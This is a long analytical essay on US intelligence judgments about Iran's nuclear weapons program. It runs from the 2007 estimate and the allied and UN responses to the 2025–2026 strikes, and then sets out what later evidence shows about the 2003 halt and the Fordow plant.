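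A president who was sure the damage was severe could read such a report and hardly change his mind. Suppose he starts with odds of nine to one that the damage is severe, and a hurried report of limited damage is twice as likely to appear if the damage is limited as if it is severe. The report lowers his odds to nine to two, which takes the probability of severe damage from 90 percent to about 82 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the main problem was the basis for the president's initial confidence, not the report's low grade. Trump had declared success before anyone could have inspected the sites.

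By 26 June Hegseth had better arguments. Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative* reports that he cited CIA, Israeli and international assessments that the strikes had "severely damaged" the program and set it back by years. That describes less damage than "obliterated" but much more than "limited". The DIA's first estimate of the damage may well have been too low, in which case the analysts were right to give it a low confidence grade.

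### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei on the first day. Trump said on 1 March that the strikes were necessary to remove an "imminent nuclear threat". On 4 March he told congressional leaders that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon if the United States had not struck within two weeks. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had said the day before that his agency had no evidence that Iran was building a bomb. *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (Hall and Schneid, 2026) reports these statements together with the resignation of Joe Kent, director of the National Counterterrorism Center, who wrote that Iran posed "no imminent threat".

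Gabbard testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March, the day after Kent resigned. Her prepared text, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), said that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program and that there had been "no efforts since then to try to rebuild" it. It also said that the agencies were watching for signs of whether Iran's leaders would authorize a weapons program.

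She read none of this aloud. According to the transcript her office published, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she said instead that before the war Iran "was trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure" and was still refusing to meet its nuclear obligations. The two versions could both be true, because a country can repair tunnels or laboratories without rebuilding its centrifuge halls. But a senator who heard only the spoken version would have thought Iran much more threatening.

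Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Gabbard whether she had dropped the passage because Trump had called the threat imminent. She said that time was running long and she had skipped some portions. That explains little, because the replacement she read out was fewer than thirty words shorter than the original, and she had added a tribute to a retiring general at the start.

The prepared text would have been awkward for Trump. It supported his boast about the 2025 strikes, but if they had obliterated the enrichment program and Iran had not begun to rebuild it, Iran could hardly have been two weeks from a bomb the following February.

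Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the agencies had judged that Iran posed an imminent nuclear threat. Gabbard replied that only the president can determine what is imminent. Fingar, too, had written that policymakers should decide what to do. But how soon Iran could have had a weapon is a factual question, and the agencies had been answering it in print for two decades. Her answer left the president to judge a fact on which he had based his case for war. Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026) reports that John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, did call Iran an "immediate threat", but he did not say that an Iranian attack had been about to happen.

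The administration also discounted forecasts about the war itself. Before it began, the National Intelligence Council judged that even a large assault would probably not bring down the Iranian government. Responsible Statecraft's *Like Iraq, key intelligence before Iran strikes was ignored* cites Washington Post reporting on this judgment and argues that leaders welcome information that permits action and sideline information that constrains it. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* reports that Ratcliffe called the options for changing the regime "farcical". Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* concludes that "intelligence failure" is the wrong label because, on the public record, the agencies assessed Iran's capabilities and gave warnings.

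### When a finding constrains a president

| Finding | Stated grade | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iran had not restarted its weapons program by mid-2007 | Moderate | Bush wrote that he could not have justified a strike |
| Iran was not building a weapon, March 2025 | None | Trump called it wrong, and the United States struck in June |
| The June 2025 strikes did limited damage | Low | Officials cited the grade as a reason to dismiss it |
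| Iran had made no effort to rebuild enrichment, March 2026 | None | Gabbard left it out of her spoken testimony during the war |

The confidence levels do not predict how the presidents responded. Bush felt bound by a moderate-confidence judgment, while Trump rejected one that Gabbard had stated without any hedge. This suggests that officials used the DIA's low confidence grade to argue against a report they would have attacked anyway. Still, the grade made the report easier to attack because Hegseth could quote it against the agency. Critics had no such grade to quote against "obliterated" or "two weeks". A hedged finding is therefore easier to attack than an unhedged claim, even when the claim has less evidence behind it.

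Whether the president needed to persuade anyone mattered more. Bush was trying to keep other governments behind sanctions, and he knew the Iraq war had damaged his credibility. Zenko quotes him as predicting in 2006 that people would ask how they could trust the intelligence on Iran when it had failed in Iraq. He could not easily ask those governments to trust the agencies on everything except their most prominent finding. Treverton pointed out in The New World's *US spy chief* that the decision to invade Iraq at least rested on a vote in Congress, though that vote was based on flawed intelligence. Trump did not put the Iran war to a vote, so a contrary finding could not influence one.

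Bush's advisers mattered too, because Gates and the military chiefs opposed a strike for their own reasons. The estimate strengthened a side that was already winning. The finding was also new in 2007, and it contradicted what the president had been saying. By 2025 it was an old judgment that the agencies "continued" to hold, and some conservatives had long since dismissed it. The Washington Examiner commentary *The intelligence community fails on Iran* still cites the 2007 estimate as an example of officials playing politics.

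The two presidents also faced different situations. In 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and Israel had already started the war. Bush might have acted differently if Iran had had that stockpile during his presidency, so how each man treated intelligence cannot fully explain the contrast.

Neither president said in advance what finding would be enough to justify force or to rule it out. During Barack Obama's presidency, Zenko asked how good the intelligence would have to be to justify an attack and in what form the public would see it. Without an answer beforehand, a president can change the standard after hearing the evidence. Trump's case for force in June 2025 rested on how close Iran was to a weapon, while the agencies had reported on whether it was building one.

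### American assessments since the war began

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026 to end the war. The draft required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). CNA's *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks* (2026) reported that by 10 July Trump was saying the ceasefire was over but talks would continue. In early December the talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes and the United States was blockading Iranian ports, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

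In July news organizations reported two new American assessments within days of each other. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported the judgment that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position. Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reported the assessment that the new supreme leader, Ali Khamenei's son, wanted a nuclear warhead that Iran could mount on a long-range missile.

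If the second report is accurate, the agencies have moved far from the judgment they had repeated since 2007, at least on what Iran's leader wants. He could want a warhead without having authorized work on one, and the published summary of the assessment gives no confidence level. The change came after two rounds of American bombing. Gates had warned Bush in 2008 that an attack would have this effect, though the new leader may have wanted a weapon before the war.

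## How other governments read and used the finding

Foreign governments had the same three pages as the American public. Most had already taken a position on Iran's enrichment, and few changed it. They emphasized the parts that supported their case. Iran celebrated the finding of a halt, while Britain and France stressed the weapons program that had come before it.

### Iran

On 5 December, two days after the release, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told a rally in the western city of Ilam that Iran was "victorious" and the Americans "empty-handed" (Trade Arabia, *Iran declares victory after US atom report*, 2007). He also promised to press ahead with the nuclear program (Taipei Times, 2007). Sanati's *Tame US Intelligence Report Won't Stop Sanctions* (2007) quoted him as calling the estimate the "final blow" to those who wished Iran ill and the country's biggest victory of the century.

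President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad celebrated a finding that his government could not accept. If Iran halted a nuclear weapons program in 2003, it must have had one, and the American agencies were as confident of the program as of the halt. Iranian officials welcomed the report but continued to insist that their nuclear program had always been peaceful. In practice they accepted only that Washington had been wrong to accuse Iran of seeking a bomb.

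Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, Mohammad Khazaee, took the same position on 3 March 2008, when he told the Security Council that the program had been and would remain "absolutely peaceful". He also quoted an IAEA official as saying that nearly all the American intelligence the agency had received since 2002 had proved wrong. The official was talking about tips to inspectors, but a government that took this view of American intelligence had little reason to treat an American estimate as vindication.

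Iran also tried to use the finding to open talks. According to *Iran* (2008), a briefing by Security Council Report, a group that follows the Council's work, Ahmadinejad said on 11 December that there should be a dialogue with the United States. Ali Larijani, who had until recently been Iran's nuclear negotiator, suggested face-to-face talks with the six powers handling the nuclear issue: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany.

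Sanati doubted that the estimate was much of a victory, because it might reduce the threat of war without ending the sanctions. In the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Decoding the U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Weapons Program* (2007), the Israeli political scientist Gerald Steinberg called it a mixed blessing for Tehran. He argued that Iran's leaders had been presenting their nuclear capability as an accomplished fact, and the Americans now judged that a bomb was years away.

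### The inspectors

Mohamed ElBaradei welcomed the estimate on 4 December. He said it "tallies" with his agency's statements over the years that there was "no concrete evidence" of an ongoing weapons program or undeclared nuclear facilities in Iran (IAEA 2007). He thought the estimate should help to defuse the crisis, wanted it to prompt Iran to answer the agency's remaining questions, and urged all sides to start negotiating without delay.

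The inspectors' position differed from the American one more than ElBaradei's word "tallies" suggests. The inspectors, with their limited authority, had not found a weapons program, while the Americans said they had evidence that one had existed and then stopped. ElBaradei also left out the estimate's confidence levels when he summarized it as concluding that Iran had had no ongoing program since autumn 2003. The US agencies had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the program by mid-2007.

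A senior official close to the IAEA was less pleased. "To be frank, we are more skeptical," the official told The New York Times (Sciolino, 2007, *Monitoring Agency Praises U.S. Report, But Keeps Wary Eye on Iran*). The official did not fully accept the American analysis, said "we are not that generous with Iran", and found the claim of a halt "somewhat surprising". This one anonymous official may not have spoken for the agency, but the doubt is understandable. In August 2007 Iran and the IAEA had agreed a work plan that set a schedule for Iran to answer the open questions about its past activities, and inspectors were still waiting for some of the answers. A finding that seemed to clear Iran might have made it less willing to supply them.

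### Britain, France and Germany

The first European reaction came on the day of the release, when a spokesperson, apparently for the British government, said that the conclusions "justify the action already taken by the international community" (Iran Watch, *Statement by Spokesperson on the U.S. National Intelligence Estimate*, 2007). Three days later David Miliband, the British foreign secretary, published an article in the Financial Times titled "Why we must not take the pressure off Iran".

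The British and French governments told other Security Council members that the estimate had made them more worried. According to Security Council Report's summary of their view, the estimate revealed that Iran had been working toward nuclear weapons until 2003, in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two governments reached the conclusion about the treaty themselves, as Bush had done.

On 14 December the European Union renewed its support for further UN sanctions and for additional measures of its own, and Germany later joined Britain and France in sponsoring the new resolution. But some EU members preferred to combine a resolution with a new diplomatic initiative, and in early 2008 several European countries wanted to move slowly, according to IDSA, an Indian defense institute.

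Newspapers reacted more cheerfully than ministers. The German weekly Die Zeit ran the headline "Phew! There'll Be No World War Then!" An article in World Politics Review criticized European journalists for celebrating the halt and passing over the news that Iran's military had been pursuing a bomb until 2003.

### Russia, China and the reactor at Bushehr

Russia and China had been resisting new sanctions before the estimate appeared, and it gave them another argument. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said the report would be a factor in deciding whether the UN needed to impose more sanctions. On 13 December China's ambassador to the UN, Wang Guangya, said China wanted a "dual track", meaning new diplomacy alongside a new resolution. Neither government ruled out a resolution, but both seemed to think it less urgent than before.

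On the same day, Russia and Iran signed an agreement to complete the nuclear power plant that Russia was building at Bushehr. Russia began delivering the fuel that month, after several postponements. This gave up some leverage, because delays at Bushehr had been a way to put pressure on Iran. Goodman and Bowen note that Russia had announced a twelve-month delay at the plant in October 2003, at the height of the dispute over Iran's undeclared activities.

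The estimate probably did not prompt Russia's fuel delivery, since Russia and Iran are unlikely to have negotiated the completion of a reactor in the ten days after the estimate's release. It may well have made the delivery easier to defend, though. The delivery was legal. Zalmay Khalilzad, the American ambassador, reminded the Council that its first sanctions resolution exempted fuel for reactors of this type, and he said that Bush supported Russia's decision. The Americans also used the delivery against Iran, arguing that a country with a supply of Russian fuel did not need to enrich uranium.

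The estimate probably had more influence on some of the Council's ten elected members. South Africa issued a formal statement about it on 7 December. According to the South African Government's *Foreign Affairs on National Intelligence Estimate of Iran's nuclear capabilities* (2007), an American diplomat had briefed South Africa's representative at the IAEA that week. Indonesia doubted that Iran threatened international peace, since nobody had proved that it was developing a military program. Security Council Report's *February 2008 Monthly Forecast* (2008) said that the estimate seemed to have revived the question of whether the Council should be handling the matter at that stage.

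### Did the estimate weaken the sanctions?

According to Treverton, Bush complained that momentum for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese after the estimate's release. Bush also quoted the journalist David Sanger's point that the estimate had, paradoxically, relieved the pressure that it credited with stopping Iran's weapons work. Phillips wrote that the release had set back American efforts to contain Iran. The Israeli analyst Ephraim Kam disagreed in INSS's *The Devaluation of the National Intelligence Estimate of the Iranian Threat*, which he wrote three weeks after the Security Council adopted its third sanctions resolution. He thought the estimate had had "no real impact" on the effort to impose more sanctions.

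The complaint could mean that the resolution was delayed or that it was weakened. The evidence for a delay is better.

The Security Council adopted its second sanctions resolution on 24 March 2007 and its third, Resolution 1803, on 3 March 2008. No one outside the American government saw the estimate until more than eight months after the second resolution, so it can explain at most the last three months of the delay.

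The push for more sanctions was already struggling in November. ECFR's *On Iran, the wind goes out of the balloon*, a commentary from a European think tank, attributes the slowdown to ElBaradei's report that month. After the report, China missed a meeting of the Council's permanent members, citing a scheduling conflict, and Chinese officials said privately that they had not yet seen enough evidence for more sanctions. On 29 November, four days before the Estimate's release, Security Council Report's *December 2007 Monthly Forecast* (2007) said it was unclear whether a draft would appear in December.

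Work on a new resolution then picked up briefly. On 30 November Javier Solana, the EU's envoy, met Iran's negotiator and called the talks "disappointing". On 1 December senior officials from the six powers agreed to start work on the resolution's contents. The estimate appeared on 3 December.

By mid-December, diplomats were saying that the UN would not issue new sanctions until 2008. Fox News' *U.N. Won't Issue New Sanctions Against Iran Until Early 2008, Diplomats Say* (2007) reports that they blamed serious differences between the Western governments, which wanted tough measures, and Russia and China, which did not. Wang said there was little time left in the month. Security Council Report, however, concluded that the delay seemed to reflect a "lower sense of urgency" after the estimate's release.

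The foreign ministers of the six powers agreed on the elements of a draft resolution in Berlin on 22 January, seven weeks after the estimate's release. The Council adopted the resolution six weeks later. Those six weeks were due more to the IAEA than to the estimate, because South Africa wanted to wait for ElBaradei's next report, which he issued on 22 February. Even without the estimate, the six powers would have needed some weeks to write a draft over the end-of-year holidays. The estimate therefore probably delayed the sanctions campaign by several weeks, and perhaps by a month or more.

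**Dilution.** Resolution 1803 was certainly mild. The full text, in the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Restrictions on Iran’s Proliferation-Sensitive Nuclear Activities* (2008), contains some binding measures and several requests:

- States had to freeze the assets of 13 more people and 12 more companies, and stop five people connected with the nuclear program from entering or crossing their territory.
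- They had to stop selling Iran a longer list of goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, with an exception for reactors like Bushehr.
- The Council only "calls upon" states to be vigilant about export credits for trade with Iran and about Iranian banks, in particular Bank Melli and Bank Saderat.
- It also only "calls upon" them to inspect the cargo of two Iranian carriers, and only where they have reasonable grounds for suspicion.

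The United States had imposed its own financial sanctions on both banks the previous October (Arms Control Association, *Security Council Adopts More Iran Sanctions*, 2008), but neither bank is on the resolution's list of companies whose assets states had to freeze.

Western governments had wanted stronger sanctions. RIA Novosti's *Tehran hopes new UN sanctions against Iran will be shelved* (2008) reported that the Berlin draft fell short of the steps Washington had proposed, and IDSA (2008) reported that Russia and China had resisted harsher British and French proposals. The text was weakened little after January, when it already consisted mainly of extra names, a travel ban and appeals for vigilance. South Africa's ambassador, Dumisani Kumalo, complained in March that the sponsors had kept to the text they had tabled before ElBaradei's February report. Libya, South Africa and Vietnam feared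 that the requested cargo inspections might cause clashes at sea, so the sponsors' main change was to add wording that tied inspections to national law and the law of the sea. Vietnam also obtained some friendlier language about the IAEA's role and Iran's cooperation.

The six powers therefore did most of the weakening among themselves, before 22 January. The estimate, then seven weeks old, might have helped Russia and China to hold out, but both had resisted strong measures before and had large business interests in Iran. In return for supporting the resolution, they required a renewed offer of incentives to Iran, which had no obvious connection to weapons work in 2003. A Russian diplomat told the Arms Control Association that Moscow needed the better offer to support the draft. A Chinese spokesman said afterward that the resolution was meant to restart talks and "not to punish Iran", according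 to the Acronym Institute's *UNSCR on Nonproliferation, Statements by Permanent Members of the Security Council* (2008). Without the estimate, the resolution would very likely still have been modest, though perhaps slightly stronger.

The vote is slightly better evidence of an effect. The two earlier sanctions resolutions had passed unanimously, and this one passed by 14 votes to none, with Indonesia abstaining. Kumalo, who voted in favor to preserve the Council's unity, said that the situation had changed since the release of the estimate. But he also stressed that Iran had been answering the IAEA's questions, and Indonesia's ambassador relied on the same point to explain the abstention. Iran had agreed to the work plan four months before the release, so both governments could have made that argument without the estimate.

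The estimate also did not change the legal case for sanctions. The Council acted because Iran had not suspended enrichment and its heavy-water projects, and because Iran disputed the IAEA's right to check design information. Iran did not deny that it was still enriching uranium. The resolution mentions neither the estimate nor the weapons work that the estimate judged Iran had stopped. Kam was therefore right that the estimate did not prevent a third round of sanctions, but "no real impact" goes too far, because the estimate almost certainly slowed the talks. Bush was wrong about Britain and France, which kept pushing for more sanctions.

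### Why allied services disagreed about a restart

Governments near Iran liked the estimate least. The Saudis were angry about it, and Israel disagreed with part of it. Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister, said it was "apparently true" that Iran had stopped its military nuclear program in 2003 for a time, but that "in our estimation" it had since apparently continued with a program to produce a weapon. Israel suggested that the work had resumed in 2005.

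Other allied judgments leaked in September 2009. The New York Times reported that German intelligence officials believed the weapons work had never stopped. It also reported that French officials had hinted that the IAEA knew more about the work than it had published. The Financial Times reported that Britain thought Iran had been designing a warhead again since late 2004 or early 2005. The American agencies still held to their 2007 view.

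| | Did weapons work stop in 2003? | Had it restarted by 2007? |
|---|---|---|
| American agencies | Yes, high confidence | No, moderate confidence |
| Israel, December 2007 | Apparently, for a time | Apparently yes |
| Britain, leaked 2009 | Yes | Yes, around the end of 2004 |
| Germany, leaked 2009 | No | It had never stopped |

These judgments cannot all be right if everyone meant the same thing by weapons work, and the allies shared at least some of the evidence. The Germans, for instance, had supplied the laptop, but its drawings were too old to show whether work continued after 2003. The Americans relied on their 2007 intercepts to answer that question, and other services presumably had their own sources. Goodman and Bowen suggested that assessments from friendly services such as Israel's might have contributed to the estimate, or that the Americans might have ignored them. None of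 the governments published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the disagreement was about facts.

Part of the disagreement may have been over definitions. The Americans did not count Iran's continuing research with commercial and conventional military uses as part of the halted program. A service that did count it could have looked at the same laboratories and reported that the weapons work had continued. Steinberg wrote that Israel would treat Iran as a nuclear weapons state once it had the technology to make enough fissile material for a bomb. By that much broader standard, a pause in warhead design hardly matters. He also wrote that Israeli analysts had long warned the Americans about a possible secret program built around a small plutonium reactor, as in North Korea. The estimate's footnote leaves out that route.

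Steinberg's main explanation was that the two countries could not afford the same mistakes. Israel was the likeliest target of an Iranian bomb and could not risk underestimating the threat, so it used "worst-case" analysis and concentrated on what Iran could do, while the United States had far greater military strength to fall back on. Suppose that missing a restart would cost a country ten times as much as a false alarm. It should then prepare for a restart whenever it thinks the probability is above

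1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 0.09

Suppose two countries both put the chance that Iran has restarted its weapons work at 25 percent. A country that would lose far more from missing a restart than from a false alarm should act as though Iran had restarted, while one that would lose equally from either mistake should wait until the probability passes 50 percent. They should act differently even though they agree about the evidence. The numbers are invented, but the effect is real and could account for much of the difference between Washington's and Jerusalem's positions.

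The danger of being wrong justifies precautions, but it does not justify saying that the work has resumed. A government that says Iran is "apparently continuing" because a mistake would be too dangerous mixes policy into its description of the facts, and its allies can no longer tell how strong the evidence is. Steinberg suspected the opposite fault in the Americans, who he thought might be underestimating Iran to repair their reputation after Iraq. He also thought they had more room for political influence because they had less at stake. Political motives could also distort the judgment of a government that wants its ally to keep threatening force. Israeli officials were treating 2008 as the critical year for stopping Iran, but Iran did not have a weapon by the end of that year.

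The American and Israeli positions were also closer than their public dispute suggested. The estimate judged with moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted its weapons work, which left a fair chance that it had, and McConnell soon conceded that the agencies did not know. Barak hedged too, saying that Iran had "apparently" restarted the work, but he gave no confidence level. Nobody outside the Israeli government could tell whether he thought a restart was nearly certain or only too dangerous to rule out.

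## What later evidence shows about the halt

In 2007 governments argued over whether Iran had stopped its weapons work, but none of them published their evidence. Much more is public now. The United States, Britain and France exposed a secret enrichment plant in 2009, Israel announced in 2018 that it had taken part of Iran's records from Tehran, and the IAEA reported on the weapons work in 2011, 2015 and 2025. It is now fairly clear that Iran had a large, organized weapons program and shut most of it down in late 2003. Some of the research probably continued. By mid-2007 Iran was also building the secret enrichment plant, which fell within the estimate's definition of a "nuclear weapons program".

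### The program before 2003

The judgment that has held up best is that Iranian military entities were working on nuclear weapons, under government direction, until fall 2003. In a November report, the IAEA (2011) described the AMAD Plan, an organization run by the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh that did most of its work in 2002 and 2003. One project was meant to supply uranium for a secret enrichment program. Another studied how to fit a new payload into the nose of the Shahab-3 missile. Inspectors eventually saw documents connecting the two projects.

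Much of this came from more than a thousand pages that a member state had shown the inspectors in 2005, apparently the laptop files that the American analysts already had. But the IAEA also used information from more than ten governments, satellite images, interviews and Iran's own statements. It found that the sources agreed on technical content, people and dates.

In its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a "coordinated effort" relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003. Iran denied that the AMAD Plan had existed, though it confirmed much of what the agency knew about the organizations involved. The agency thought the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills.

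That last view now looks too mild. On 30 April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israel had taken about 55,000 pages and as many computer files from a secret Iranian archive, which Israeli officials thought was about a fifth of the whole. After a Harvard team visited Israel for a briefing in January 2019, Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019) reported in *The Iran Nuclear Archive* that Iran had approved and budgeted a plan to build five 10-kiloton weapons and carry out an underground test. According to the Israelis, by the time of the halt Iran had finished a weapon design and was digging a tunnel at the Parchin military complex to make uranium components. It still had hardly any centrifuges running.

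The team had no authentication expert and nobody who read Farsi. It saw only what the Israelis chose to show, so it could not tell whether the archive also held papers that would help Iran's case. Israel's government was campaigning against the 2015 nuclear agreement at the time, and Iran dismissed the archive as a fabrication. Still, the team found the archive's detail and its fit with other records convincing. The most important match concerns Parchin, where inspectors in 2015 had suspected from satellite images that Iran once kept a large chamber for explosives tests. They found the building refurbished and the chamber gone, but the archive contains many photographs of the chamber.

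If Iran did have a finished design, Phillips was right to worry in 2008 that it had stopped because it needed only the uranium. A state gives up much less by pausing after the design is complete than by pausing at the start.

The IAEA returned to the subject in 2025, at the request of its Board. Its inspectors concluded that three undeclared locations had been "part of an undeclared structured nuclear program" until the early 2000s, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that has studied Iran's program for many years, identifies the three as Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan in its *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). Iran kept leftover nuclear material or equipment at a fourth site from 2009 to 2018.

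The new finding also changed the case on compliance. In 2015 the IAEA had found no credible sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material to weapons work, and thought any uranium available to the AMAD Plan was too little to distinguish from measurement error. In 2025 it concluded that some of the activities had used undeclared nuclear material. Inspectors have clear authority over such material, but not over a design study. Iran replied in an *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that there was no credible evidence of any proliferation risk, and cited the 2015 assessment.

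### What stopped and what carried on

The IAEA's 2011 account of the halt is close to the American one. Governments had told the inspectors that senior Iranian officials issued a "halt order" in late 2003 and that work on the AMAD Plan stopped "rather abruptly". Staff stayed on to write up their results, and workers then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces. This fits the conversations that American agencies reportedly intercepted in 2007, in which Iranian officials complained about the program's closure. But the IAEA did not name the governments, and the United States may well have been one of them. If so, the two accounts partly share a source, and their agreement is weaker evidence of a halt.

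The same report describes work after the halt. Some activities resumed, and Fakhrizadeh stayed in charge through a series of new organizations. The first had at least seven centers doing open research for conventional military purposes, some of it with possible nuclear uses. The inspectors admitted that they knew less about the years after 2003 than about those before.

By 2015 they had formed a clearer view:

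- Iran had done computer modeling of a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were "incomplete and fragmented".
- The activities after 2003 "were not part of a coordinated effort".
- The inspectors had no credible indications of relevant activities after 2009.

They also recorded one government's report that in about 2006 Iran had begun a four-year program on a neutron source, the part that starts the chain reaction, but they did not adopt it as their own finding. The dates in their own findings leave a gap in 2004, which suggests a real stop followed by a small restart. Britain reportedly believed roughly this in 2009.

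David Albright, a former inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, reads the archive differently. In *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2018), he, Heinonen and Stricker argued that Iran had reorganized the program in 2003 and hidden it better. Their best evidence is a set of minutes from August and September 2003. The committee in charge of warhead development, known as Project 110, met eight times to carry out new instructions from the defense minister. Its members decided to move research they could explain as something else to universities and institutes, and to keep the rest secret. A defense ministry official assured them that "the amount of personnel in the overt and covert parts will not decrease". A planning document from the same period directs the secret part toward "the completion of the existing timetable of building nuclear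 weapons".

The planners also separated "contaminating" work, which could leave traces of nuclear material, from work that would not. They scheduled the contaminating work for later and wanted it to be portable. On 25 October Fakhrizadeh wrote that "the general aim is to announce the closure of Project Amad" while special activities continued under the heading of scientific development.

If genuine, these documents are strong evidence of what managers planned in the weeks around the halt, but the IAEA's findings for the following years describe something much smaller than a program still on its old timetable. Albright and colleagues also reproduce several later documents. In a leaked memorandum of December 2005, Fakhrizadeh addressed the heads of 12 departments, and a list from the archive names officials who later ran parts of the dispersed program. These show that an organization survived,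 but not how much weapons work it did. A 2007 plan for four years of neutron research, which mentions mobile laboratories, gives more information about the work. But it is also a plan, and eight years later the IAEA expressed doubts about coordination. The archive mostly ends in the mid-2000s and cannot show how much of the earlier or later plans Iran carried out.

Fakhrizadeh's note also suggests how the officers whom the Americans overheard in 2007 could have been sincere but mistaken. Iran denied having an AMAD Plan and never told the public it had closed one, so the announcement he had in mind was presumably for people inside the system. Some of the officers may have heard it without knowing about the work that continued.

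### "Halt" and "program"

Albright had taken a different view in 2011. After the IAEA published its annex that November, he told Inter Press Service that he was comforted by new evidence that "pressure worked" and that Iran had stopped what the agency called a structured program. The 2003 minutes explain much of his change of mind, but his 2011 and 2018 positions are also closer than they sound, because a structured program could have stopped while other weapons work continued.

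The Harvard team had seen some of the same material and reached a conclusion between the two. Arnold and colleagues described a "halt to most of the program in late 2003". They accepted that the large-scale work had stopped and that Iran had not yet installed the equipment in the Parchin tunnel. But they concluded that program leaders had continued some coordinated research, partly in secret, to fill technical gaps.

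Everyone but Iran accepts that a big effort to manufacture weapons ended in 2003 and that some research continued. Whether Iran halted its program depends on how the program is defined. If it means the AMAD Plan, with its budget, five planned warheads and factory, Iran halted it. But the estimate's footnote defines the program by kinds of work and sets no minimum size. By that definition, even a few physicists modeling an implosion in a university office count as a nuclear weapons program, and Iran halted its program only briefly, if at all.

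The analysts evidently did not mean that, since they listed Iran's continuing research with commercial and conventional military uses separately, under judgment D. The overt half of the plan in the minutes fits that description, so the agencies may have seen it and not counted it as part of the program, as Albright did.

The disagreement over the covert half is about facts. The Harvard team and Albright believe a coordinated remnant survived, while the IAEA concluded in 2015 that the later work was uncoordinated. The inspectors did not have the 2003 minutes then. They have since had Israel's full collection, and in 2025 they still dated the end of the "structured" program to the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* noted that they also found "no credible indications" of an ongoing one. That is some reason to think Iran carried out less of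 the plan than the minutes suggest.

Albright and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that "there is no evidence that the program was ever fully halted". This wording leaves anyone who thinks Iran stopped completely to prove it, which nobody could do from outside. Porter had accused the American analysts of the same habit before 2007. In *Iran Building Nuclear Weapons*, Albright (2022) used another term, describing a "readiness program" that would replace a traditional weapons program and let Iran build weapons on demand with less need for secret development. A government with such a program could truthfully say that it was not building a bomb.

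The evidence best supports the two dissenters, the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council, which had only moderate confidence that the halt covered Iran's entire nuclear weapons program. According to the Israelis, both they and the Americans had known about a tunnel at Parchin, but neither had recognized it as nuclear. Moderate confidence was the better grade because the agencies had missed a major facility in a program they believed they had penetrated deeply.

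### The plant near Qom

On 25 September 2009 the American, British and French governments revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant in tunnels about 20 kilometers north of Qom. The plant, called Fordow, had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran declared it only after the IAEA had learned of it from others.

Under judgment F, the analysts had written that Iran's covert conversion and enrichment efforts "probably had not been restarted through at least mid-2007". Whether Fordow contradicts them depends first on when Iran began to build it, and there are several answers:

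- Iran told the IAEA that construction had begun in the second half of 2007.
- The IAEA found that work at the site had begun between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009).
- The United States also says 2006, according to NTI, a nonproliferation group.
- The Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* puts the start after January 2006 and before June 2007.

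Only Iran's date is compatible with the judgment, but it is the least likely date because a satellite image from 17 June 2007 already shows renewed construction (Institute for Science and International Security, 2009).

An Inter Press Service article in October 2009 argued that Iran must have begun the plant later than American officials were then saying, because the agencies had judged in 2007 that covert enrichment had probably not restarted. But that judgment was hedged and concerned activity that nobody had seen, so it is poor evidence against a photograph. The senior American official whose account the article disputed had told reporters that construction began before March 2007, when Iran renounced its duty to report new plants early. By the US government's later account, then, Iran was building a secret enrichment plant before the date to which the estimate's judgment applied.

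Judgment F was wrong on its most natural reading, which counts the construction at Fordow as enrichment work. The judgment refers to enrichment "activity", and nobody has reported that centrifuges were running at Fordow in 2007, so a defender could argue that digging tunnels did not count. But the footnote uses the wider phrase "enrichment-related work", which diplomats normally take to include building a plant. The Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment-related activities, and Iran Watch treated the construction as a violation of that order.

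If Iran had resumed covert enrichment work by mid-2007, it had restarted part of its nuclear weapons program, because the estimate's footnote defines the program to include such work. The agencies' broader judgment, made with moderate confidence, that Iran had not restarted the program was then also wrong. They could have avoided this by leaving enrichment out of the definition, but most of their critics wanted it to include more enrichment work.

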